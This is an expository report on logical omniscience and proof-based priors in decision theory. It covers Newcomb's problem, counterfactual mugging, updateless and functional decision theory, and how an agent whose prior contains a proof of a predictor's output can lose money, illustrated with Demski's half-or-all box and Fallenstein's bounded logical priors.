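# Logical omniscience and proof-based priors in agents that are predicted

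## What is logical omniscience, and why does it matter to an agent that is being predicted?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes, including every theorem of mathematics. Standard probability theory makes this assumption, and decision theory inherits it. The idealisation is harmless for most purposes, such as pricing insurance, but it causes problems when the agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation. For example, a computer program may have already calculated what the agent will do and set the agent's rewards accordingly. The program's output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π, so an agent that knew all of mathematics would know that output before it began to deliberate. The problem belongs to both decision theory and the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic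 or arithmetic already settles but that the reasoner has not had time to work out.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known decision of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) follows the usual telling, in which a player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. (In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque.) The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

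In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, the predictor is an alien named Omega. Before the player chooses, Omega puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicts that the player will take only that box. Omega has left by the time the player chooses, so nothing the player does then can change what is in the box.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
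|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet if Omega is reliable, nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers, with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

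The two lines of reasoning correspond to formulas that differ in a single term. Let a be an action, e an outcome, u(e) the value of that outcome to the agent, and s a hidden state of the world, here Omega's prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest conditional expected utility, which Everitt and colleagues write in this way:

EU(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

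P(e | a) is the probability of e given a, that is, P(e and a) divided by P(a). The agent supposes that it takes a, works out how probable each prediction would then be, and averages the payoffs using those probabilities as weights. If Omega is right 99% of the time whichever way the player chooses, and the player values money in proportion to its amount, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing is worth more whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

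Causal decision theory replaces P(s | a) with P(s), because the action does not cause the prediction. The weights are then the same for both actions, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever they are. So the case for one-boxing requires P(s | a) to differ between actions. In this subject, "influence" over the predictor means this dependence of P(s | a) on the action, as it appears in the agent's own evaluation, and involves no physical causation.

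Nozick's predictor was a being with an impressive record, and a player could be uncertain about it as one is uncertain about a person. Logical omniscience becomes relevant when Omega is a program. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone predicting an AI system may have its source code. Suppose Omega is a deterministic program that takes the agent's code as input and prints either "one-box" or "two-box". Omega's code and the agent's code determine what it prints, just as two numbers determine their product. An agent that has both pieces of code can still be unsure of the prediction, but only because it has not done the mathematics, not because it lacks information about the physical world.

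### Why the probability axioms imply omniscience

Probability theory has no place for that kind of ignorance. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives a convenient set of axioms for assigning probabilities to sentences. Such an assignment is coherent if

- a trivially true sentence has probability 1;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same probability;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

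Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers, which covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Let φ be any theorem of PA. Given those axioms, φ is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "0 = 0", because both hold whenever the axioms do. The second condition therefore gives the two sentences the same probability, and the first condition makes that probability 1. The third condition then gives the negation of φ probability 0. This derivation doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so φ gets probability 1 even if its shortest proof would fill every library on Earth.

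A coherent assignment that is certain of PA amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA, the possible worlds in which all its axioms hold. Yuan attributes this theorem to Gaifman. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Every theorem of PA is true in all of these worlds, so it has probability 1. A reasoner with such an assignment can still be unsure of sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as the consistency of PA, assuming PA is consistent.

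Betting arguments, the usual defence of the axioms, also require an agent to be certain of every theorem. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) defines degrees of belief as coherent if they never license a series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. Someone who gives a theorem probability 0.9 will think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is false. Since the theorem is true in every possible state, they will lose the 10 cents whichever state is actual.

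Yuan's example of what this leaves out is the 10^100th digit of π. Almost anyone asked about it would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the resources to compute it in reasonable time. Mathematicians handle other hard questions similarly. Before any test of divisibility, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about a hundred digits. These probabilities seem sensible, but they all violate the axioms, because the digit has the same value in every model of PA, and N is prime either in all of them or in none.

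The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, raised this problem in 1967. He wrote that a person asked to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question the same year and thought the difficulty extended from single logical truths to everything that follows from what a person knows.

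Garber argued in 1983 that the theory fails even for the empirical matters it was meant for. Einstein supported his gravitational field equations in 1915 by showing that they explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the Bayesian account, evidence e confirms a hypothesis h when P(h | e) is greater than P(h). If e is already certain, the two are equal, so old evidence cannot confirm anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour had raised this as an objection to the whole Bayesian approach. Garber thought that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that the equations entail the anomaly, and that a logically omniscient Einstein would have had nothing left to learn. He also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as a failure of rationality when ignorance of fact is not. It should be no more irrational, he wrote, to be ignorant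 of the least prime above one million (it is 1,000,003) than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress. He proposed treating "h entails e" as a sentence with no internal structure for the probability axioms to apply to, so that its probability may lie strictly between 0 and 1. This is one of several ways to build a prior that is not logically omniscient.

### Proof length and running time

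An agent that is not omniscient knows some theorems and not others, and it may know some that take long to compute, because a long calculation can have a short proof. If the predictor is a program, a long calculation by Omega therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent is ignorant of the prediction.

A proof in a formal system is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Its length is the number of symbols in the list. A program's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes before it halts. Numbers can encode programs and the stages of their execution, so PA can express statements about what programs do. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does. We can construct such a proof by writing out every stage of the run and checking that each follows from the one before, so a proof built this way gets longer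 as the run gets longer.

There may be a much shorter one. Take a program that adds up the first 10^100 odd numbers, one at a time, and prints "yes" if the total is a perfect square. No computer will ever finish the additions. But the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n² (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9), a few lines of induction establish this for every n, and it follows that the program would print "yes". Omega may be in the same position. It may simulate the agent laboriously for a trillion steps, while the structure of the code permits a one-page proof of how the simulation must end. An agent far too slow to repeat the simulation could still have that page. (An agent with enough computing power could simulate Omega outright, which brings difficulties of its own.)

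A short proof may not exist, and even if one does, it may be hard to find. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20^1000 strings of a thousand symbols, which is far too many to search blindly. An agent's knowledge about the prediction therefore depends on which proofs it has, and only loosely on how fast it or Omega can compute.

An agent's knowledge also depends on the formal system it reasons in. ZFC, the standard axiomatic set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work, is stronger than PA. It proves every arithmetical statement that PA proves, and it also proves that those statements are true, which implies that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The two systems agree on the output of any program that halts, since PA already proves the right answer and ZFC, if consistent, cannot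 prove a different one. But ZFC can have much shorter proofs of some statements that both systems prove, so an agent with a fixed limit on proof length may know more if it reasons in ZFC.

### Updateless decision theory

The decision theory in which these matters have received most attention began with a forum post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return some output Y. What S returns on input X is a single mathematical fact, so the choice of Y affects every program anywhere that runs S on X. It also affects programs that contain no copy of S but run something logically equivalent to it. A predictor can be either kind of program.

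The procedure is as follows. The designer supplies S with a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, which are the candidates for what the universe might be, and with a utility function U over the ways those programs might run, their execution histories E₁, E₂, …. For each possible output Y, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over the histories. It then returns the output that maximises

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

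Dai notes that the algorithm never explicitly performs a Bayesian update. When it receives X, it does not rule out the programs in which it would never have received X, and these can matter if something in them depends on what it would have done. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and a coin is about to be tossed. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent disposed to pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent disposed to refuse keeps its $100 either way. An agent that first updates on seeing heads considers only the case in which paying loses $100.

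P_Y comes from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which in some unspecified way supplies beliefs about what would follow from each output. The algorithm needs this subroutine because it is not logically omniscient and so cannot be sure of the consequences of its choices. Dai calls the handling of this uncertainty an open problem and regards even maximising expected utility under it as a placeholder. In the mugging, paying costs $100 on heads, and it is worthwhile only if the subroutine makes Omega's favourable prediction more than one percentage point more probable given "pay" than given "refuse". That difference has to come from the agent's uncertainty about a mathematical fact, because no calculation about the coin can supply it.

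In Dai's post, the agent chooses an output for the one input it has received. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes updateless decision theory (UDT) as a combination of two ideas. The first is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation) and then follows it for the observation it has made. The second is that the agent evaluates a choice by supposing that its decision algorithm has a different output everywhere it runs, not just that its own hardware moves differently. The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Supposing that the algorithm cooperates means supposing that both agents cooperate, so the algorithm cooperates.

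A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probability distribution it has before it takes in further information. This definition does not specify how much mathematics the prior contains. An agent can refrain from updating on a coin toss while its prior already assigns probability 1 to the theorem stating the predictor's output.

### An agent whose own action is a theorem

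A chess program is not on the board, and nothing in the position depends on how the program is written. Everitt and colleagues call a model that separates agent and environment in this way dualistic. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and that world runs its program. The agent's action is the output of that program on an input, so it is a mathematical fact, as is the prediction. If the program halts, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves which action the agent takes.

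A logically omniscient agent cannot compare actions this way. It gives probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to all the others, so P(e | a), which has P(a) as its denominator, is undefined for every alternative. Soares and Fallenstein make the point about any sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, since such an agent will select exactly one action.

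One option is to require that every action have positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues do for technical reasons. They acknowledge that the agent's model then disagrees with its actual, deterministic policy. Soares and Fallenstein are not satisfied with uncertainty brought in from outside. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. The formula may then rank the poor action first because of a correlation that has no bearing on which action is better.

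A bounded agent has a more natural source of uncertainty, because it usually does not know its own action until it finishes deliberating. Until then, each option can keep a positive probability. The agent may know the prediction before it starts deliberating, though, because Omega's output may have a proof short enough for its prior to contain.

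## What happens when the agent's prior already contains a proof of what the predictor does?

In 2018 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such an agent in the discussion of his post *Policy Approval*. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, summarised the post as arguing that an AI would not be aligned even if it optimised the true human utility function.

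Demski first used a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of π replaces the coin. His AI starts with the first million digits in memory. If Omega uses one of those digits and the digit goes against the AI, the AI gives probability 0 to the case in which Omega would have rewarded it, so it refuses to pay. A reader thought this was the right behaviour, which is hard to refute because the digit could not have been different, and an AI that refuses never misses a reward it could have had. Demski replied that his argument would not work on anyone who rejects paying in counterfactual mugging anyway, and he offered another problem in which knowing a theorem leaves the agent with less money.

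### The half-or-all box

Omega runs a fairly simple and quick algorithm, but it can predict an AI with more processing power because it uses a stronger logic or some similar trick. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half of the money, and $10 otherwise. The AI then presses a button to receive either half or all of the money.

| | Omega predicted "half" (box holds $1,000) | Omega predicted "all" (box holds $10) |
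|---|---|---|
| AI takes half | $500 | $5 |
| AI takes all | $1,000 | $10 |

As in Newcomb's problem, the greedier action pays more in each column, but here it doubles the payoff.

Suppose first that the AI has no proof about Omega and regards it as a perfect predictor. Taking half is then worth $500 and taking all is worth $10. If Omega is right with probability p whichever action the AI takes, the values are

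half: 500p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 495p

all: 10p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 − 990p

Taking half has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy, p, is above about 0.67. At 99% accuracy, taking half is worth $495.05 on average and taking all is worth $19.90. In Newcomb's problem, an accuracy of 50.05% was enough because the extra $1,000 was very small compared with the million.

Omega may be better at predicting one action than the other. Call the box "full" if it holds $1,000. Taking half is worth 5 + 495 · P(full | half), and taking all is worth 10 + 990 · P(full | all), so half is better only if

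P(full | half) > 2 · P(full | all) + 1/99

Taking half is worthwhile only if the probability of a full box given "half" exceeds twice its probability given "all" by at least about one percentage point. The AI therefore needs a good deal of influence over the prediction.

### What the proof changes

Demski then supposes that there is a short proof of exactly what Omega does, and that the AI's prior includes a database of mathematics containing it. Say the theorem is that the box holds $10. Taking half is now worth $5 and taking all is worth $10, so the AI takes all. Without the theorem, it could have left with $500, provided its prior still connected the prediction with the action.

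Omega's accuracy no longer appears in the calculation. The AI might try to bring it back by reasoning that Omega is reliable, so that taking half would be evidence of a full box. The probability axioms do not allow this. Let E be the statement that the box holds $10, and let A be any action with positive probability. If P(E) = 1, then

P(not E) = 1 − P(E) = 0

P(A and not E) ≤ P(not E) = 0

P(not E | A) = P(A and not E) / P(A) = 0

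and so P(E | A) = 1. The second line uses the third axiom in Yuan's list, by which P(not E) is the sum of P(not E and A) and P(not E and not A). Neither of these can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. Since A could be any statement of positive probability, the result also holds for whole policies, and an agent that chooses a policy gains nothing over one that chooses a single action.

Once the prediction s is certain, P(s | a) equals P(s). An evidential agent with the theorem therefore evaluates its actions exactly as a causal agent would, and it no longer has a reason to take half.

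The standard form of Newcomb's problem rules this situation out. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the agent knows how the game works but not what the prediction is. Other versions drop that condition. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss one, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the million-dollar box if and only if it predicts that the player, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent that sees two full boxes takes both, because it already knows the million is there and taking the other box adds $1,000. Demski's AI reasons the same way, but it knows the contents from a proof instead of from looking.

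The derivation applies only to agents that evaluate an action by conditioning on it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory. An agent using it supposes, as in UDT, that its decision algorithm has a different output, and it holds fixed whatever does not depend on that output. Such an agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see that both boxes are full. In Demski's problem, if the agent supposed that it takes half, it would also suppose that Omega predicted "half" and put in $1,000, regardless of the theorem in its database.

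This evaluation requires the agent to work out what would follow if a theorem were false. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But the twin prime conjecture is an open question, and it is much less clear how a mathematician who had a proof of it should reason about what would follow if it were false. Demski's AI is in a similar position to that mathematician, because it has a proof of what Omega does.

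### Why the theorem is always the bad one

A database with a proof that the box holds $1,000 would not help the AI. The AI would take all the money, since taking half would get it only $500. If Omega predicts correctly, it would have foreseen this and put in $10, which would make the theorem false, and a sound formal system does not prove false statements. A proof that the box holds $10 creates no such conflict, because the AI takes all the money, Omega predicts this, and the box does hold $10.

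The AI acts the same way in both cases because taking all pays twice as much as taking half, whatever the box contains. It takes all whenever it is certain of the contents, so a theorem about the contents can only be the $10 one. If an agent instead took half regardless of its database, Omega would fill the box, and only the $1,000 theorem could be true.

A designer who adds a proof about Omega to an AI's database also changes Omega's input, which is the agent's code, including the database. Suppose that an AI with no theorem about Omega takes half, and Omega puts in $1,000. Since Omega is a program that halts, there is a proof that it puts in $1,000 for this AI. Adding that proof to the database produces a different agent with its own prediction, while the proof is still about the old agent. The new agent would take all if it believed the theorem applied to its own box, so Omega puts in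 $10.

Demski assumes an AI for which the short proof exists but does not construct one, and the argument above shows only that the $10 theorem agrees with what the AI then does. One objection is that a proof of the prediction would also fix the AI's own action, so "half" would have probability 0 and P(E | half) would be undefined. In the version of evidential decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the agent does not consider actions of probability 0, so it would still take all.

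### An updateless agent with the theorem in its prior

Updateless decision theory is supposed to prevent this kind of loss, and Demski's AI is already updateless about its observations. For each body of evidence e that it might see, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | the AI does a when it sees e) · U(s)

Here s ranges over possible worlds, P is the AI's prior and U is its utility function. The evidence e appears only in the description of what the AI does, so the AI never updates on it. Demski says he used an updateless agent because readers might otherwise object that an agent that updates would of course fail at such problems.

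Suppose the AI has no theorem about Omega and the box is transparent. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI would take half on seeing $1,000, and $10 otherwise. An agent that updates on what it sees will take all of any sum, so Omega gives it $10. An updateless agent compares policies using its prior, in which the contents of the box are still uncertain. With a perfect predictor, a policy of taking half of a $1,000 box is worth $500, and a policy of always taking all is worth $10. The updateless agent therefore adopts the first policy, sees $1,000 and takes half.

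The agent does this while looking at the money, because what it sees does not change the probabilities it uses. Demski takes this further in a later post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. An agent that accepts UDT pays Omega in a counterfactual mugging. A week later, Omega returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The agent has known the result for a week, but its prior still gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the calculation still favours paying.

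A theorem in the prior is different because going back to the prior does not remove it. In Demski's example, P(E) = 1 in the prior too. To avoid the loss, the AI would need an earlier or weaker set of beliefs without the theorem. According to *Open problem: thin logical priors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it is "not clear how to be updateless with respect to logical facts".

The AI also sees no reason to fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because it expects seeing them to cost it money. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent would pay up to $490 beforehand to make a transparent version of Demski's box opaque. Demski's AI, however, would pay nothing to delete the theorem from its database. P(E | A) = 1 for the action of deleting it too, so the AI expects to find $10 in the box whether or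 not it deletes the theorem.

A reader of Demski's post wrote that if the proof is part of the prior, the AI seems to have no chance to influence what Omega does, but if it is not, an AI with a good decision theory can get the $500. Demski agreed with the first point. He accepted the second only if the prior, without that proof, still has enough structure for the AI to see how the decision problem plays out.

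Demski's own remedy is for the AI to evaluate its actions by the beliefs of the person it is helping, who may not know the proof. He writes that such an AI might well take all the money, but this seems to be a slip. The first AI takes all of it, so his argument works only if this one takes half. A reader asked whether he had meant "half".

### When the agent is almost certain

So far the AI has given the theorem a probability of exactly 1. Demski does not discuss an AI that is almost certain, and the calculation below is this report's own.

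Let q be the AI's probability that the box is full. The box cannot be both full and matched with "half" more often than it is full, so P(full and half) is at most q. Dividing by P(half) gives

P(full | half) ≤ q / P(half)

If q is 0.001 and the AI thinks it is equally likely to take half or all, then P(full | half) is at most 0.002. Taking half is then worth at most $5.99, less than the $10 or more it gets by taking all. Now suppose the AI instead thinks it is unlikely to take half, with P(half) = 0.05. The bound rises to 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. If the box is never full when the AI takes all, P(full | half) reaches this bound, and taking half is worth 5 + 495 × 0.02 = $14.90, against $10 for taking all. The AI should then take half, although it is 99.9% sure the box holds only $10.

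The table keeps q at 0.001 and varies only the AI's probability of taking half. Each row assumes that the box is never full given "all", so taking all is always worth $10.

| Probability of taking half | Probability of a full box given "half" | Value of taking half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | $5.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | $9.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | $14.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | $54.50 |
| 0.001 | 1 | $500 |

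Half is better on this assumption when P(half) is below 99q, which is 9.9% here. In the last row, the AI is certain of the link, the statement that Omega's prediction matches the AI's action. It therefore believes the box is full exactly when it chooses half, so it gives both the same probability and keeps all of its influence, however small q is. For example, an AI that was certain of the link but gave a full box a one-in-a-billion chance would still value half at $500 and all at $10.

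At q = 0 the result changes abruptly. If the AI is still certain of the link, "half" has probability 0 and the AI does not consider it. If "half" keeps a positive probability, the AI must believe that Omega could be wrong about it, and taking half is worth $5. The influence can therefore remain complete until the AI is certain of the prediction, rather than fading gradually as the AI becomes more confident.

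These figures depend on the AI having a probability for its own action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that have one, because they predict their own actions together with their future observations. Such agents reason in line with evidential decision theory. But a consistent value for P(half) may be hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that, under evidential decision theory in general, an agent with beliefs about its own actions needs probabilities for what its decision rule will recommend, and the rule uses those same probabilities as input. For example, if an AI starts with P(half) = 0.001 and then concludes that it should take half, its starting probability was badly wrong.

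The bound is also only an upper limit. If the AI thinks that the prediction and its action are independent, P(full | half) is 0.001. Half is then worth about $5.50 and all about $10.99, however improbable "half" is. The reason "half" is improbable also matters. If Demski's AI would take half only because of a hardware fault, like the cosmic rays in Soares and Fallenstein's example, an Omega that worked from its source code would not have foreseen the fault, so the box would almost certainly hold $10 given "half". The AI would then have no reason to take half.

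## How can a prior contain short proofs and stay uncertain about the rest?

Demski's AI is certain of some theorems and unsure of others. The probability axioms don't allow this, because they give every theorem probability 1, however long its proof. An exact description of such an AI therefore needs weaker axioms, but conditional probabilities must still make sense under them, because the AI compares its actions by conditioning on each one. In 2012, Benja Fallenstein, who later co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, worked out a simple way to weaken the axioms and described an updateless agent that uses it.

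### Logical worlds

Fallenstein takes all the sentences in the language of PA that are shorter than some fixed length. There are finitely many of them, say k. Marking each one true or false gives 2^k assignments, and Fallenstein treats each as a "logical world". Most of these worlds are impossible. In some, 1 + 1 = 2 is false, and in others a sentence and its negation are both true.

The next step removes worlds that a limited amount of mathematics can refute. Each world has a very long sentence that describes it completely, asserting everything true in it and denying everything false in it. Fallenstein deletes a world if the negation of this sentence is among the first N theorems of PA listed by a fixed program. The remaining worlds are equally probable, so the probability of a sentence is the share of them in which it is true. Tossing a fair coin for every sentence, and starting again whenever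 the result is a deleted world, would give the same distribution.

Take the ten sentences that give the possible values of the 10^100th digit of π. On their own they have 2^10 = 1,024 assignments. Once the theorems establish that exactly one of the ten is true, 10 assignments remain, and each value has probability 1/10. This is the answer most people would give, and the prior arrives at it without computing the digit. (In the full construction, other sentences about the digit could tilt these figures.)

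N has to be enormous compared with k. For a theorem to get probability 1, the list must contain not just the theorem but also a refutation of each world in which it is false. Each refutation follows easily from the theorem, but there are 2^(k−1) of them, because the theorem is false in half of the 2^k worlds. Fallenstein therefore sets the length limit at 3↑↑↑3 symbols, which is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and N at the far larger 4↑↑↑↑4. Nobody could run this construction, but its purpose is to give an exact definition that one can prove things about.

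Fallenstein offered the equal weighting as a placeholder, and it has odd effects. Suppose the list shows only that φ implies ψ. Three of the four truth assignments to these two sentences remain. φ is true in one of them and ψ in two, so the probability of φ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and that of ψ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, purely because of how many assignments are left.

### The decision algorithm

The designer gives the agent two lists. The first contains the outputs the agent may return for each input it might receive. The second contains the physical worlds the agent might be in. Each world comes with a probability p, a program U that computes the agent's utility if that world is the actual one, and a list of the values U might return. U can contain copies of the agent's code, or an Omega that reasons about that code.

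1. List every policy that uses only permitted outputs.
2. Look up the prior probability of "the agent follows m" for each policy m. If it is 0 for some policy, follow that policy and skip the remaining calculations.
3. Otherwise, compute the expected utility of each policy:

EU(m) = Σ p · Σᵤ u · P(U returns u | the agent follows m)

where the first sum runs over the physical worlds and the second over the values that U might return.

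4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using alphabetical order to break ties.
5. Return the output that this policy assigns to the input actually received.

The agent is updateless because it compares policies without using its input. It uses the input only to look up the action that the chosen policy prescribes.

Fallenstein describes step 2 as playing chicken with the universe. If the prior gives a policy probability 0, the agent follows that policy. This seemingly self-destructive rule ensures that step 3 never divides by zero, and if PA is sound, the agent never has to act on it. To see why, consider the logical world in which every sentence has its actual truth value. If PA is sound, all N theorems are true, so none of them refutes this world, and it remains. Now suppose the rule applied to some policy m. The agent would then follow m, so "the agent follows m" would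 be true in this world. Since this world remains, the sentence would have a probability of at least 1/2^k. But the rule applies only if the probability is 0, so it cannot have applied.

The N theorems therefore never rule out all the worlds in which the agent follows a given policy. A proof that the agent will not take some action may exist, but its conclusion must come after theorem N. In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example, an agent stayed uncertain of its own action only because its hardware might fail. Here the uncertainty comes from the agent's code and does not depend on possible hardware faults.

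The algorithm also halts on every input, because it enumerates a fixed number of theorems, counts a finite set of worlds and adds up a finite number of terms. It returns a permitted output whether or not the chicken rule applies, so PA can prove that the output is permitted without proving its own soundness, which it cannot do. Fallenstein also requires an early proof that each U halts with one of its listed values if the agent returns a permitted output. Each U then has exactly one value in every remaining logical world, and the conditional probabilities in step 3 add up to 1.

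### What happens as the list gets longer

Suppose one particular agent has its N written into its code, and someone else continues the list of theorems past N. Since the agent halts, PA proves what it does, and every logical world in which it does something else is eventually refuted and deleted. There are finitely many worlds, so the deletions eventually stop. From then on, the policy the agent follows has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Some sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes keep intermediate probabilities. Fallenstein did not know whether these limiting values converge as the length limit grows too.

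The agent never uses the limiting probabilities. If a designer raises N to let it see more theorems, this creates a new agent with different code, and the argument about the chicken rule applies to that agent too. The new agent knows more mathematics than the old one, but its list also ends before the full refutation of its other policies.

The chicken rule protects the agent's uncertainty about its policy, but not directly its uncertainty about Omega. The list can include a theorem about Omega's output while every policy still has positive probability.

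### The half-or-all box with two sentences

A simplified version of the construction shows what this means for Demski's box, where the agent does better by taking half if Omega foresees it. Fallenstein did not discuss this problem, and the application is this report's own. The simplified version uses only two sentences, "the agent takes half" and "the box is full", which give four logical worlds. Taking half still pays $500 if the box is full and $5 if it isn't, and taking all still pays $1,000 if the box is full and $10 if it isn't. The table shows how the agent decides with four lists of theorems, where "the link" is the theorem that the agent takes half if and only if the box is full.

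| Theorems on the list | Worlds left | Value of half | Value of all | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $252.50 | $505 | All |
| The link | 2 | $500 | $10 | Half |
| "The box is not full" | 2 | $5 | $10 | All |
| Both | 1 | Undefined | $10 | Half, by the chicken rule |

With no theorems, the box is full in half of the worlds whichever action the agent takes, so the agent sees no influence on the box and takes all. It expects $505, but if Omega predicts it correctly, it will leave with $10. The agent in the third row also leaves with $10, because what it knows about Omega is the wrong thing. Only the agent that knows the link and nothing more gets $500.

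In the last row, the link and the theorem that the box is not full leave only one world, in which the agent takes all. "Half" has probability 0, so the chicken rule makes the agent take half. The link then implies that the box is full, which contradicts the other theorem, so at least one of the two is false. A sound list of theorems can therefore never produce this row.

To keep its influence in this problem, the agent mainly needs to know one half of the link, that Omega will not fill the box for someone who takes everything. Suppose the list contains only "if the agent takes all, the box is not full". Taking half is then worth $252.50 and taking all is worth $10, so the agent takes half. Now suppose the list contains only "if the agent takes half, the box is full". Taking half is then worth a certain $500. But the box is still full in one of the two worlds in which the agent takes all,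 so taking all is worth $505, and the agent takes all.

### Learning without a proof

Fallenstein developed the idea from reading Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), describes Gaifman's system as assigning probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and requiring consistency only along deductions that stay inside the set. Gaifman's system limits which sentences a proof may pass through, whereas Fallenstein's limits how many theorems the agent has listed. If every proof of Omega's output passes through some sentence outside Gaifman's set, the agent can remain unsure of the output even though one of those proofs is short.

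Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, his belief implied that 0 = 1, but he still had sensible beliefs about arithmetic. Multiplying the two factors takes less than a page, so his mistake had more to do with the difficulty of finding the proof than with its length.

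*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) limits a third quantity, the number of nested uses of "for every" and "there is". For any such limit there is a finite list of mutually exclusive descriptions of what kinds of individuals exist, and Huang's agent spreads its probability over these. Logically equivalent statements may get different probabilities, because finding the equivalences would require a theorem prover, and the beliefs are supposed to guide that prover. The agent only has to give a positive probability to every description it has not refuted. The list grows faster than exponentially as the limit rises, so Huang presents the analysis as a thought experiment.

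A difficulty with Fallenstein's equal weighting is that the agent learns almost nothing from examples. Suppose Omega plays a long series of games, and the prior covers the general claim "Omega is right in every game" together with 1,000 instances of it, one for each of the first 1,000 games. Suppose also that the only relevant theorems are that the claim implies each instance. If the claim is true, all the instances are true, which gives one world. If it is false, the instances can be true or false in any combination, which gives 2^1000 worlds. The agent then checks the first 900 games and finds that Omega was right every time. One world remains in which the claim is true, and 2^100 in which it is false. The probability that Omega is right in game 901 is

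(1 + 2^99) / (1 + 2^100)

which exceeds 1/2 by far less than any amount that could matter. Nozick's player trusted the predictor because of its record. In this example a perfect record of 900 games gives the agent no reason to think that Omega will be right about it, so it would have to get the link from a proof.

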